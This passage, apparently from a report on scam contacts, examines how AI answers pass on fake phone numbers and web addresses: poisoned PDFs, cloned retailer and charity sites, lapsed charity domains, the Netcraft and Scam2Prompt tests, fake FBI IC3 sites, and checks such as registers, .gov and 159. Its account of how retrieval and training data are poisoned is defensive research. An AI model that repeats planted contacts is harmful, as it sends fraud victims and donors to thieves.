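When the Commission issued the rule, it also proposed extending it to companies that supply goods or services they know, or have reason to know, will be used for impersonation. Under such a provision, a detailed warning from researchers could become important evidence of what a company knew. But the provision might not cover an AI provider, because answering the public's questions is different from supplying a fraudster.

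Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is another obstacle for a caller who sues the provider. Under it, an online service may not be treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The protection does not cover information that the service helped to create or develop, even in part. Whether it covers AI-written answers is disputed. During Supreme Court oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that text an AI system generates goes beyond selecting other people's content and would not be protected. The Court decided the case without ruling on Section 230.

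The answer may depend on how the false number got there. The provider would struggle to describe a hallucinated number as another person's information, because no one else provided it. If the contact was poisoned, the provider can point to the PDF and argue that its system only passed on what the fraudster had written. But if the model called the number "official" when the page did not, the caller might reply that she relied on something the system added. In a 2008 case about the flatmate-finding site Roommates.com, a federal appeals court asked whether a website had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. Adding "official" seems to meet that test better than only copying the number.

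Even if Section 230 did not protect the provider, the caller would still have to show that it owed her a duty of care and breached it, and American courts often restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. The provider would also point to its warnings that answers may be wrong. Such warnings helped OpenAI in 2025, when a Georgia court rejected the radio host Mark Walters's claim that ChatGPT had defamed him. But the journalist who received the false statements about Walters had not believed them, while a caller who gives her card number to a fake airline agent clearly believed the contact details were real.

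A claim against the hacked university would be even weaker, because the university is also a victim and has no dealings with the caller. In the United States, Section 230 would usually protect it from liability for what strangers put on its site. The impersonated airline has no general duty to search the web for people using its name. It can sue them under trademark law but does not have to. A customer might have a stronger claim if the airline had printed a dead phone number on her ticket, but she would still need to show that this caused her loss.

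Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, requires businesses in sectors that the government designates to prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams, with penalties of up to about A$50 million. The government said it would start with banks, phone companies, social media, direct messaging and paid search advertising. If a false number reached an AI Overview through a planted PDF, the bank that handles the payment and the phone company that carries the call would have duties under that starting list, but the search engine would have none for the answer itself, because the number is not an advertisement.

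The European Union's reform focuses on who refunds the victim. Under the payment services deal that Parliament and member-state negotiators reached in November 2025, a bank must refund a customer who approved a payment because a fraudster posed as that bank, if the customer reports the fraud to the police and the bank. This would help someone who called a false number for their own bank, but not one for Lufthansa. The deal also lets a bank that has paid such a refund recover money from an online platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. If that rule covers AI-written answers, a company that closes a well-documented report without opening the pages it lists could have to reimburse banks for refunds to people who later call the false number.

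## Fake charity websites and what a charity register confirms

People who give to a fake charity may never discover the fraud because they expect nothing in return, whereas someone who pays a fake airline agent usually finds out when the ticket doesn't arrive. Disasters suit fraudsters particularly well, since many people decide to give within a few days, often to a country whose organisations they have never dealt with.

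### Imitations of Jamaica's hurricane appeal

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025, and the government opened a donation site called Support Jamaica the same day. At the launch, a minister said officials already knew of people trying to collect money in the country's name. She told donors that a site without .gov.jm in its address is not an official government site, according to Jamaica Information Service's *Government establishes website to mobilise support after hurricane Melissa passes* (2025).

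The Jamaica Cyber Incident Response Team, a government unit, found imitation sites by monitoring new domains for names that resembled the appeal's. Its first public notice, *Jamaica Cyber Incident Response Team Issues Urgent Warning*, from Jamaica's Office of the Prime Minister, lists eight. By 30 October the team had identified at least 28, the Jamaica Gleaner (2025) reported. The sites were at various stages of construction, and the team expected some to open within days, so it had found at least those before they could take any money.

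Netcraft, a company that detects and removes fraudulent websites, examined one fake relief fund in *Hurricane Melissa Jamaica Relief Scams*. Its maker had saved the page on a home computer and added a screenshot of a Bitcoin payment code. The screenshot's file name contained the date 2 November, five days after the storm. Each suggested donation had its own Bitcoin address and a list of recent donors, but Bitcoin's public ledger showed no payments to any of the addresses, so the donors were almost certainly invented. The $500 donation button had "1,000.00 USD" beside it.

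Netcraft lists 13 other suspicious addresses, including all eight from the government's notice. It may have taken those eight from the notice, so the overlap is weak corroboration. Netcraft also says most of the sites asked for cryptocurrency, whereas the government described its eight as unfinished. Both can be true if the sites were finished after the government's notice, but Netcraft doesn't give evidence for each site.

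The response team said it was working with domain registrars, the companies that sell web addresses, to shut the sites down. Most were inactive by the time Netcraft wrote about them, but Netcraft doesn't say who removed them, and some may never have gone live. On 17 November, *Hurricane Melissa cyber security threats* (2025), from the regional security agency CARICOM IMPACS, still put the number at more than 28. That figure probably repeats the October count, so it isn't good evidence that new sites had stopped appearing. None of these accounts gives an amount lost.

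The .gov.jm test works because the Jamaican government controls who can use that ending. But donors have to look at the end of the domain, because two of the eight imitations had the letters "gov" and "jm" in the middle of the name. The notice's advice to look for a padlock is much weaker, because a padlock shows that the connection is encrypted, and a fraudster can get the necessary certificate for free.

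Most charities have no equivalent ending, since anyone can register a .org address. New York's attorney general advised donors to check whether an emailed appeal is genuine by contacting the named charity or visiting its website, according to the Jamaica Gleaner. This is good advice if the donor can find the charity's real website, but an AI system might direct her to a copy.

### ChatGPT and a retailer that had closed

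No published investigation appears to document an AI system recommending a fake charity to a donor. Vigilance Security's study of planted contacts mentions two charities, but the reports don't establish how they were involved. The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because researchers have mostly asked AI systems about shops, banks and airlines.

The nearest documented case concerns Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer that went into administration, a form of insolvency, in January 2026 and was absorbed by the clothing company Next. In June, The Guardian reported that ChatGPT was recommending copies of the retailer's website. Ask Silver, a British service that checks suspected scams, had asked ChatGPT for popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags. According to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT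 search results*, the answer listed products and prices and linked to sources, some of which were fraudulent sites.

Cloned retail websites offered discounts of up to 80% and stole the payment details of people who ordered, Shah (2026) reports in *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites*. National Trading Standards and Ask Silver say in a joint statement, *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, that AI recommendations were sending such sites hundreds of visitors a day, but they don't explain how this was measured.

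Retrieval is a likelier explanation than the one the statement suggests, that criminals had put malicious documents into the models' training data. ChatGPT linked to the sites as sources, and the retailer had collapsed only five months earlier, so a model might well have finished training before the copies existed. Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by removing the sites from its search index. That would stop ChatGPT from retrieving them, but other search systems could still find them on the web.

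Landymore reports in *ChatGPT Caught Recommending “Products” That Are Just Scams* that Anna Jones of Ask Silver thought the fraudsters were exploiting the lack of an official Russell & Bromley site. Customers kept searching for the brand, but its real shop could no longer appear above the copies in search results. The best answer would have been that Russell & Bromley had closed its own site and Next now owned the brand. An AI system is unlikely to give this answer if the question assumes that the shop still exists and the retrieved pages appear to confirm it.

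This kind of fraud can happen without a closure. One of the five copied sites in the National Trading Standards statement imitated Dunelm, a home furnishings chain that was still trading. The other four imitated Russell & Bromley, but five examples that a scam checker happened to collect can't show how much a closure increases the risk.

### What a closed charity leaves behind

A charity that closes or merges can leave a similar gap, which may last longer. People still find its name in wills, on old leaflets and on lists of local services, but its former staff no longer search for imitators or answer enquiries about suspicious emails. If nobody renews its domain, a stranger can buy the charity's former address, which is more convincing than a lookalike.

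When James Brockbank, who runs the marketing agency Digitaloft, asked ChatGPT to recommend online casinos, one of its sources was a gambling page on the former domain of NVA, an arts charity that closed in 2018. More than 9,000 other domains still linked to that address, including those of the BBC and CNN. ChatGPT also drew on the former domains of a drug and alcohol charity and another charity when it recommended bookmakers.

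Brockbank thinks ChatGPT used these pages because the domains had good reputations. This is plausible, but he also noticed that the pages had recent dates, which may have mattered as much. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Recommendations Potentially Influenced By Hacked Sites* describes the work as personal testing, not a comprehensive study. The testing doesn't show ChatGPT presenting any of the new sites as charities. Even so, a model that had memorised the drug and alcohol charity's old address could send a person who wants to stop drinking to a betting page.

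After a merger, the cheapest protection is for the successor charity to keep renewing the old domain and redirect visitors to its own site. A charity that closes without a successor could ask a larger organisation in the same field to do this. Trustees also need to correct directories and partner websites, because a referral service that copies an old list can keep giving out the address for years.

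### Login addresses that nobody owned

An AI system can also give a wrong web address even when it hasn't found a fake website. Netcraft tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family of models for this in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, published by early July 2025. Netcraft asked the models where to log in to 50 brands, using everyday questions such as one from a user who had lost a bookmark.

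The answers contained 131 different hostnames on 97 domains. A hostname is the full name of a site or one of its parts, and several can share a domain. Netcraft sorted the domains as follows:

| Who controlled the domain | Domains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The correct brand | 64 | 66% |
| Nobody, or the site was parked or inactive | 28 | 29% |
| An unrelated legitimate business | 5 | 5% |

Netcraft says that 34% of the 131 hostnames did not belong to the brand, but its own breakdown shows that the figure is 33 of the 97 domains. It is not the share of answers that were wrong, either. Each domain counts once, whether the model gave it in one answer or a hundred, and models tend to repeat a correct address while varying their mistakes. If the model had given each correct domain ten times and each wrong one once, the proportion of wrong answers would have been

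33 ÷ (640 + 33) ≈ 4.9%.

Netcraft doesn't publish the counts needed to calculate the real rate. Techlicious also points out that Netcraft doesn't say whether it used a live chatbot that could check its links.

In Netcraft's breakdown, none of the 33 wrong domains led to a fraudulent site, though a criminal could have registered the unclaimed ones. In a separate example, Netcraft found that the AI search engine Perplexity had put a fake Wells Fargo login page above the bank's own site. Netcraft attributes this to AI rather than search manipulation, but Perplexity searches the web, and one example can't rule out manipulation.

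Credit unions and regional banks did worse than global companies, which fits the earlier explanation of why models get rare facts wrong. A small charity could register a few likely misspellings of its address, but Netcraft argues that models can invent too many addresses to register them all. Gal Moyal of the security company Noma Security told Information Security Buzz that AI systems should confirm who owns a domain before recommending it for a login. This check would catch a domain with no owner. It would also catch a copied site if it used an independent record of the brand's official domain, but not if it only confirmed that the site existed.

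### Scam addresses learned in training

Some wrong addresses come from real scam pages in a model's training data. In November 2024, a programmer lost about $2,500 after asking ChatGPT for code to trade on a cryptocurrency platform. The platform had no official programming interface, and ChatGPT used a fraudulent one that required him to send his wallet's private key. As in the Russell & Bromley case, an impostor had supplied something people wanted that no official source provided.

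Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026), in *Scam2Prompt*, tested whether this was an isolated case. They found 28,570 pages that still loaded among about 307,000 scam addresses from two lists. Language models read the text of these pages and wrote programming requests on the same subjects. Four models released around 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, then wrote the code without searching the web. A program counted as malicious if any of three detection services flagged an address in it.

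On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address, ranging from 3.19% to 5.94% depending on the pair of models. The tests produced more than a million programs, so chance has little effect on these figures. But they don't show how often ordinary programmers receive scam addresses, because every request began with a scam page.

The researchers then collected 1,377 requests that had produced malicious code from all four models and gave them to seven models released in 2025. The malicious share ranged from 12.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 47.3% for a version of DeepSeek, with GPT-5 at 22.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 34.3%. Chen and colleagues describe these as stress-test rates because they chose requests already known to cause trouble. About a quarter of the requests mentioned a scam address outright. Excluding them raised Gemini's rate slightly, to 13.8%, and DeepSeek's to 48.8%.

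Gemini did best partly because its filters blocked about 40% of the requests. Of the programs it completed, 22.3% were malicious, close to GPT-5's 24.7%. Such a filter would work poorly for charity questions because it would also block many ordinary requests.

Letting GPT-4o search the web and telling it to check every address reduced its rate on the benchmark from 50.0% to 29.4%. Chen and colleagues recommend comparing addresses with lists of known scams before the user sees them. That would help against established fraud, but a charity site that opened yesterday might not be on any list. New disaster sites are also less likely to enter a model through training, since many disappear within weeks, so retrieval is the greater concern.

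### Later tests of shopping answers

Two tests from 2026 asked live AI systems about shops. In one, Searchable, a company that tracks AI answers, put more than 72,000 questions about British retailers to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Infobae reports that about one in 15 answers with web addresses included a link that was dead or led to a copycat site or a different business.

In September, the brand protection company Podqi asked the same three systems about 151 brands and collected 6,795 answers. Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. According to Pplware's *Black Friday e Natal*, 351 of the 718 domains Podqi called risky were suspected of imitating brands or selling counterfeits, and the other 367 were inactive, so many of the links could not have defrauded anyone at the time. The rates also include answers that warned the user about the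 site. Of the answers with a risky site, 9% gave a warning and 57% recommended the site as a place to shop.

Podqi's results can't be compared directly with Netcraft's 34%. Across the three systems, about 9% of the answers Podqi tested contained a risky site, but risky sites made up 718 of the 4,437 domains, or 16%, so counting domains can make the problem look larger than counting answers. The share of risky answers fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of testing. Clubic's *Chatbots IA* notes that Podqi used a different AI model to classify the sites in each round, so the fall may not be due to improvements by the AI companies.

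The finding most relevant to charities is that questions about regional websites produced a risky site in 16% of answers, including answers about some 40 brands with no local shops. International charities often have national branches with separate websites, so a donor has good reason to ask for one and may not suspect an invented answer. Podqi sells protection against fake sites, and one of the brands it tested is a client, so an independent test with charities would be valuable.

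### Save the Children in two registers

A charity register is most useful when an AI system recommends an organisation that doesn't exist. In tests by the marketing agency Fractl, the highest rate at which AI models recommended an invented company was 100% of runs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026). A donor who searched a register for an invented charity would probably find no entry, which would be a good reason to ask questions before giving.

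A real charity takes more work to check. Different organisations use the name Save the Children in different countries, for example, and the name on an appeal may not be the full legal one.

In the United States, the donor opens the Tax Exempt Organization Search, run by the tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). She can search by name or by employer identification number, a nine-digit tax number. The American charity is Save the Children Federation, Inc., of Fairfield, Connecticut, number 06-0726487. The basic entry gives its name and location and confirms that it can receive tax-deductible donations. To find a website or phone number, the donor has to open one of the charity's annual returns (Form 990), which has boxes for both on the first page.

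In England and Wales, she searches the Charity Commission's register. The British charity's legal name is The Save the Children Fund, and its registered number is 213890. The entry lists its purposes, trustees, accounts and filing record. Its contact page gives the charity's address, phone number, email and website, so she can go directly from the register to the official domain.

| What the donor wants to know | IRS search | Charity Commission register |
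|---|---|---|
| Is there a charity with this legal name? | Yes | Yes |
| Which website does it use? | In some annual returns | On the contact page, if supplied |
| What is its phone number? | In some annual returns | On the contact page, if supplied |
| Which bank account does it use? | No | No |
| Did it send this appeal? | No | No |

The order of these steps matters because a fake site can display the real charity's number, 213890. As in the Quellmoor example, looking up that number would confirm that the charity is registered, but not that the site belongs to it. The donor needs to find the charity in the register and compare the website listed there with the one that sent her there.

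The charity supplies its own contact details, so the register is good evidence of which website the charity claimed when it last updated those details. It does not show who controls that website today. Neither register lists a bank account, so the safest course is to open the listed website and donate there. British banks check the name on an account before many transfers, which can reveal that the account belongs to a private individual, but there is no such check for a Bitcoin address.

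### Similar names, old entries and unlisted groups

Registration doesn't prove that a charity is honest. In 2022 The New York Times reported that the IRS had approved 76 fake charities that shared a mailbox, some with names similar to those of the American Cancer Society and United Way. A donor who looked up one of those names would have found a valid entry. Comparing its identification number with the one on the well-known charity's official site would have shown that they were different organizations.

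An honest charity's entry can also be out of date. The IRS automatically withdraws an organisation's tax exemption if it fails to file for three years in a row, so a small charity can stop operating and remain listed for about three years. With extensions, large charities may have more than ten months after their financial year ends to file a return. If a charity changes its website soon after filing, the old address could remain the latest on record for a year or longer. Charities in England and Wales have ten months to file, and the register shows which ones are late. A late return doesn't prove that a charity has closed, but it is a reason to call.

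Donors need to look up closed or merged charities separately, in the Charity Commission's records of removed charities or its register of mergers, which helps gifts in wills reach a successor. A donor who finds an old charity only among the removed entries should not trust a website still collecting in its name, even if the address was once correct.

Many genuine groups don't appear in these registers. American churches don't have to apply to the IRS for recognition, and neither do many organisations with annual receipts of $5,000 or less. In England and Wales, most charities with an income below £5,000 don't have to register. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own regulators. A church kitchen feeding its neighbours after Melissa would have had no reason to be in an American or British register.

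If an AI system treated every unlisted group as fake, it would steer money and people in need away from some of the nearest help. It would do better to say that it found no entry, that small groups often have none, and that the user can confirm the group through someone local. The amount of checking needed depends on what the user plans to do. Collecting a meal from a church hall requires less trust than sending $500 to its organiser's personal account.

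People seeking help also need protection from fake charities. Netcraft warns that some disaster sites collect personal data through forms for "relief registration" or "aid verification". A family that has lost its home may expect to provide identity documents, so a site can be unsafe even if it doesn't ask for money.

### Charity data inside AI assistants

An assistant can search these records itself if a developer connects it to them. In December 2025 Anthropic launched Claude for Nonprofits, which included a connector that lets Claude query Candid's database during a conversation. Candid is an American organisation that collects information about charities and their funders. Anthropic also announced connectors to Benevity and Blackbaud, which supply software for charitable giving.

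Candid combines IRS records with information that charities add to their own profiles. Its data can include a charity's legal name, identification number, address, mission, finances and website. That makes it more useful for a referral than the IRS's basic download of eligible charities, which has the name, number, location and tax status but no website. The Charity Commission for England and Wales offers its register as a free download with fields for a phone number, email address and website. A developer could use those fields to check referrals to charities there without relying on a general web search.

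The assistant would need to find the right legal entity, confirm that it was still registered and copy the contact detail without changing it. If the website field were blank, the assistant should leave the web address out, because filling it in from memory would bring back the errors Netcraft found. It should also tell the user where the detail came from and, if the data include a date, when the charity last updated it.

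These connections only help if someone uses them. Claude for Nonprofits is mainly for people who work at charities, and a donor using an ordinary chatbot may get an answer from a web search instead. A charity database would also be the wrong place to look for Support Jamaica, because it was a government appeal. The assistant would have to recognise that and check for the .gov.jm ending, or it might reject the official site and recommend an imitation with a name that sounds like a charity's.

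## Imitations of the FBI's fraud complaint site

Fraudsters have also copied the website of the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where the FBI takes complaints about online crime. Americans who realise they have paid a fake charity or a fake airline agent will probably be told to report it to the FBI, and IC3 is the usual place to do so. It received just over a million complaints in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

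The FBI (2025) warned about copies of its fraud complaint site on 19 September 2025. Fraudsters often create such sites by altering the spelling of a real web address or changing its ending. The fraudsters wanted names, home addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and banking information. The FBI said that people could land on a copy while looking for the real site to file a report. It named no copies and gave no number of victims, so the warning is good evidence that copies existed, but it does not show that many people used them.

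Reporters at the technology site BleepingComputer found several imitations of the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). One displayed the real site's warning about people who impersonate IC3 staff, according to Red Hot Cyber, a security news site. The warning might have reassured visitors who had heard about the impostors.

In July 2026 the FBI described a copy of the site that fraudsters had promoted on social media with AI-generated videos of a senior FBI leader urging people to file complaints there. The complaint form worked, but every other link led back to the home page. The form collected a name, phone number, email address, type of scam and estimated loss. It then displayed a reference number and a message that someone would be in touch.

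This form didn't ask for bank details, which may have made it seem safer. But a fraudster would learn from the answers whom to call, what story to use and roughly how much the person had been able to pay last time. The visitor would also be expecting the call. Nick Tausek of the security company Swimlane said the scheme had come to resemble "an official government process from start to finish", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Warns of Deepfake Videos Impersonating IC3 Leadership*.

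### Offers to recover lost money

In recovery fraud, someone offers to get back money a person has lost to fraud, then charges or robs her again. Fraudsters call this second attempt "reloading", according to ConsumerAffairs' *FBI warns scammers are posing as agents to victimize fraud victims again* (2026).

Between December 2023 and February 2025, the FBI (2025) received more than 100 reports of people posing as IC3 staff. In one version, fraudsters created fake profiles of women and joined online groups for fraud victims. They said they had lost money too and recommended a man on Telegram, a messaging app, who called himself IC3's "Chief Director". He claimed to have recovered the victims' money and used that claim to access their financial information. The advice to contact IC3 was sound and seemed to come from a fellow victim with nothing to gain, but the contact detail was false.

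In another version, which the FBI described in 2026, a victim tells the fraudsters that she is going to report them, so they know to impersonate the FBI. A supposed agent then contacts her on Facebook Messenger and sends a link to "update" her report.

Others pose as lawyers. In August 2025 the FBI warned that they may know the exact dates and amounts of a victim's earlier transfers. They may tell her to open an account at a foreign bank, whose website is also fake, and add her to a WhatsApp group where supposed bankers and lawyers ask for fees to release her money. If she hasn't yet reported the fraud, the people most likely to know about her transfers, apart from her bank, are the thieves, though this knowledge can look like proof that the impostors have seen an official file.

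Fraudsters usually make the first approach, but in June 2024 the FBI said that some victims hoping to recover their funds had themselves contacted fraudsters through legitimate-looking websites. An AI system could lead someone to these fraudsters by listing one of those websites when she asks for help.

### How much victims reported losing

The FBI received 10,516 complaints about recovery scams in 2025, with reported losses of $1.4 billion. That is about $133,000 per complaint, compared with an average of $20,699 for all complaints to IC3. According to a note in the FBI's report, the losses may include money lost in the earlier scam. A person who lost $130,000 to a fake investment and then $3,000 to a fake lawyer might appear as a loss of $133,000. ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams* repeats the $1.4 billion figure without this qualification.

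The FBI puts the figures in its chapter on cryptocurrency, so they may leave out people who lost money in other ways. They also aren't directly comparable with the $9.9 million the FBI reported for the year to February 2024, which covers only cryptocurrency victims whom fake law firms exploited further. Most of the difference probably comes from what each figure counts.

Average reported losses rose with age, from about $27,000 for people in their twenties to $214,000 for those aged 60 and over. The oldest group filed 29% of the recovery complaints that gave an age but accounted for 48% of the losses. They may have had more savings to lose in the first fraud, so these figures don't show that older people are easier to fool.

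Complaints about government impostors in general seem to be rising. The FBI's annual report lists 32,424 complaints in 2025, with losses of $798 million. A later FBI notice lists nearly 61,000 complaints and more than $1.6 billion in losses from January 2025 to July 2026, according to Blessing's *Police and government impostors drew nearly 61,000 FBI complaints*. If both figures use the same category, the monthly average rose from about 2,700 in 2025 to about 4,100 in the first seven months of 2026.

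The FTC also recorded a 40% rise in reports of government impostors in 2025, but attributed part of it to fake messages about unpaid road tolls. Most of the contacts described in the FBI's later notice were unsolicited phone calls. Neither agency's totals measure how many people reached a copy of IC3 while looking for the real site.

### Why people reporting fraud are easy to target

People who have just lost money may be distracted or distraught, and Malwarebytes' *Scammers are impersonating the FBI to steal your personal data* (2025) argues that this makes them more likely to give away sensitive information again. Malwarebytes sells security software and offers no measurements, but its argument is plausible given the circumstances in which people file complaints.

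Someone trying to report fraud is looking for an authority, and an FBI seal makes a fake site look like one. Like someone who dials a false airline number, they made the first contact themselves, so they have little reason to be suspicious.

People filing a fraud complaint expect to give personal details. The FBI asks them for the date, amount and type of each payment and the account numbers involved, so questions about their bank don't help them tell a copy from the real site, IC3. A request for money is a sign of a copy, because the FBI says IC3 never asks for payment to recover lost funds. But that request may come only after they have filled in the form.

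Her hurry is reasonable too. IC3 has a Recovery Asset Team that tries to freeze stolen money, and it depends on people reporting quickly. Malwarebytes cites a 66% success rate for the team in 2024. If victims are told to slow down, some could therefore lose their best chance of getting their money back. The team's success also makes an impostor who claims to have recovered the funds more believable.

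A person who has filed a genuine complaint can't dismiss every later call, because staff from a local FBI office may contact them for more information, although IC3 itself doesn't contact people directly. According to Blessing, the FBI advises people to look up an agency's official, publicly listed number instead of using one that a caller provides. This is good advice if the number comes from the agency's own website, but a planted number can also be publicly listed, and people may ask an AI system for the number.

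### "Report it to the FBI" in an AI answer

An AI system's referral to IC3 can fail if the fraud victim reaches a copy of the site, even though there is little doubt that IC3 exists and takes fraud complaints. If the answer names IC3 without giving its web address, the victim has to search for it, and the FBI says people could find the copies that way.

The FBI has not published the rate at which people land on copies of the IC3 site, but even a low rate would matter. If, hypothetically, one person had landed on a copy for every 1,000 complaints that IC3 received in 2025, about 1,000 people would have done so. At the average loss for all complaints, they would already have lost about $21 million in total.

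The FBI's warnings about the copies mention search engines, advertisements, social media and direct messages, but do not document an AI system sending anyone to a copy. The closest evidence concerns businesses, such as the cloned shops that National Trading Standards warned about and the wrong login addresses in Netcraft's test. Neither example involved a government complaint site or a recovery service. These examples show that AI systems can give out an imitator's address, but not how often they would give one to a fraud victim.

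A model is probably less likely to invent a wrong address for IC3 than for a small bank, because ic3.gov appears on many government and news pages. But it could still retrieve an imitation of the site.

Netcraft argued that users are far more likely to follow a wrong address when an AI system gives it confidently, according to Cybersecurity Help's *AI chatbots fall for phishing scams*. One of Netcraft's test questions came from an imagined user who wanted to be sure of reaching the right site, as josephcsible notes in *AI Chatbots Mislead Users with Wrong URLs for Major Companies*. A fraud victim might use an assistant in the same way, as a check on what she has found elsewhere. This may be common, since more than half of the 4,189 British adults in a 2025 survey by the consumer group Which? said they use AI to search the web, according to Laughlin, in *Can you trust AI?*

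The victim might instead ask which company can recover her money. IC3 says on its home page that it doesn't work with law firms or cryptocurrency services to recover funds, and the FBI says that no law firm is an authorised partner of the US government. An AI system can therefore tell her that any firm claiming such a partnership is lying. Some lawyers who take fraud cases are genuine, so it shouldn't tell her that they are all criminals.

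In August 2025 the FBI suggested checking a lawyer's identity by asking for video verification or a photo of their licence. Eleven months later, it warned that fraudsters use AI-generated video in live calls, so seeing a lawyer on video is now weak evidence that they are real. A refusal to appear on camera is still a bad sign. It would be safer to find the lawyer in the records of the state body that licenses lawyers and call the number listed there.

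In 2024 the FBI also advised people to be wary of recovery companies with a minimal online presence. This advice still helps people spot careless fraudsters, but not those who plant dozens of pages about themselves.

### What a .gov address proves

Unlike .com and .org addresses, .gov addresses are open only to public bodies. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that runs the domain, checks applicants. The address is therefore much better evidence that a site is genuine than anything on the page.

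| What the visitor sees | Could a copy have it? |
|---|---|
| The FBI seal and page layout | Yes |
| A banner calling it an official government site | Yes |
| A warning about impostors | Yes, and one did |
| A padlock | Yes |
| A reference number for the complaint | Yes, and one did |
| The address ic3.gov | Only if someone took control of the FBI's domain |

A .gov ending proves that a domain belongs to an American public body, but not which one. A small town can have a .gov address too. The FBI therefore tells people to check the whole address, not just the ending. The FBI has published IC3's exact address, so any other address for it is wrong. The absence of .gov is weaker evidence against a local agency, since some genuine ones use ordinary domains.

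A restricted domain such as .gov is most useful when a public body gives its own contact details there. The FBI controls both its website and its phone lines, so its site is the best source for its numbers. The same isn't true of a false airline number on a hacked .gov page. Someone could hack the FBI's site too, but its staff would have good reason to notice if callers began reaching someone else.

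This evidence applies only to outgoing calls. In March 2025 the FBI's Philadelphia office said that fraudsters were routinely making government agencies' real numbers appear on victims' phones, according to Malwarebytes. A number from the FBI's website is a good one to dial, but seeing it on an incoming call is very weak evidence that the FBI is calling.

### Typing the address or searching for the name

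The FBI advises people to type ic3.gov into the browser's address bar instead of using a search engine. It tells those who do search to avoid sponsored results, which it says are usually paid imitators, and to check that the address is correct.

The .gov rules control who can register a .gov address, but not which sites a search engine shows for "IC3" or "report fraud to the FBI". A fraudster can buy an advertisement beside the real result or try to get a copy of the site ranked above it. The .gov address protects people only if they read it before filling in the form, and someone who is upset and in a hurry may not.

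Users who type the address avoid the search results, but they have to know it. If they misspell the part before .gov, they are unlikely to reach a fraudster's site, because fraudsters would have trouble registering a .gov name. They will probably get an error message or another public body's site. Getting the ending wrong is more dangerous, because a fraudster can easily register the same name under an ending such as .com.

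An AI system can reduce both risks by giving the full address in plain text and checking where each link leads before showing it. The check has to compare the whole domain with the official one, because a program that only looked for "gov" in the address would have accepted two of the imitations of Jamaica's hurricane appeal.

Another approach is to build the assistant into the official site. *New GOV.UK chatbot*, a guide from LITRG, which campaigns on tax for people with low incomes, says the British government launched GOV.UK Chat in May 2026 to help people understand the information on its website. If such an assistant retrieves only official pages, a copied site can't enter its answers through retrieval. But people must first reach the real GOV.UK, and anyone who searches for the chatbot by name could still land on an imitation.

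## Fixed numbers and checked directories

In Britain, customers of most banks can call their bank without looking up its number. They dial 159, say the bank's name or choose it on the keypad, and are connected to its customer service. White (2025) explains these steps in *Martin Lewis*, a guide on the consumer site MoneySavingExpert, and says the call costs the same as a national-rate call.

Stop Scams UK, an industry body, launched the 159 hotline with the Global Cyber Alliance in 2021, mainly for people who had received a suspicious call about money. It works just as well for someone who would otherwise ask an AI system for their bank's number. The pilot began with five banking groups (Barclays, Lloyds, NatWest, Santander and Starling), according to Cavaglieri's *Can the new 159 anti-fraud hotline stop impersonation scams?* Stop Scams UK's *Stop, hang up, call 159* now lists 27 brands,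 including HSBC, Monzo, Nationwide and Revolut. The 21 brands on an earlier list already held 99.2% of British current accounts, according to Stop Scams UK's *159 passes one million calls*.

### How many people dial 159

People had made 75,000 calls to 159 by April 2022, about six months after its launch, according to Mobile UK's *STOP SCAMS UK 159 Short Code Number Generates 75,000 Calls* (2022). The total passed one million around the start of 2025, when Stop Scams UK reported more than 1,600 calls a day. Stop Scams UK's *What your membership delivered in 2025-26* (2026) reports more than 400,000 connected calls for the year and a 29% rise in daily call volume.

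These figures are hard to reconcile. At 1,600 calls a day, the annual total would be 584,000, and a 29% rise would take it above 750,000. Perhaps the earlier figure counts every call made and the later one only calls that got through to a bank. Some callers probably hang up at the menu or name a bank that isn't on the list. If so, a large share of calls never reach a bank, which would be worth knowing before an AI system recommends the number to everyone.

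Stop Scams UK also gives a hypothetical example in which 1% of the year's calls each prevent a loss of £1,000, saving £4.5 million in total. The average loss to bank impersonation is £8,800, according to the same document. At that average, about one call in 880 would have to prevent a fraud to save the same amount. That seems plausible for a service that people call when they are suspicious, but Stop Scams UK has not published how many frauds it has prevented.

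### Why a fraudster can't rent 159

Ofcom's *The National Telephone Numbering Plan* (2025), which sets out what British phone numbers are for, includes 159 among the numbers that the regulator does not allocate to individual companies. A fraudster therefore cannot rent 159 the way he could rent an ordinary number to plant on the web. To receive its calls, he would have to change the routing inside a phone company or the 159 service, which is much harder than uploading a PDF to a university website.

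A language model will also rarely get the number wrong from memory, as with a national emergency number. The number replaces 27 others, and a reader who knows it has three digits can spot a longer one as false.

The main weakness of 159 is that it works only if the caller's phone company has joined, because the numbering plan classes it as a code that each company uses within its own network. The police number 101 and the health service number 111, by contrast, are codes that every public network can use for the same service. Stop Scams UK lists eight companies that have joined, among them BT, O2, Three and Vodafone, and has acknowledged that a few providers had no connection. The list may be incomplete, since *How To Avoid Bank Scams with One Simple Number*, from the small phone company Phonely, says that Phonely customers can dial 159 too. In April 2025, Three confirmed a fault that affected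 159 calls from some Android phones on its network.

If a call to 159 fails, the customer may search for her bank's number, which 159 was meant to make unnecessary. An AI system that recommends 159 should therefore also mention the number on the back of her card, especially if she is abroad, where the British numbering plan doesn't apply.

White says that nobody can spoof 159, which is true only when the customer makes the call. Report Fraud's *Police forces being impersonated in scam calls using ‘spoofed’ phone numbers* warns that caller ID doesn't prove who is calling. 159 never calls anyone, so an incoming call that displays the number is spoofed.

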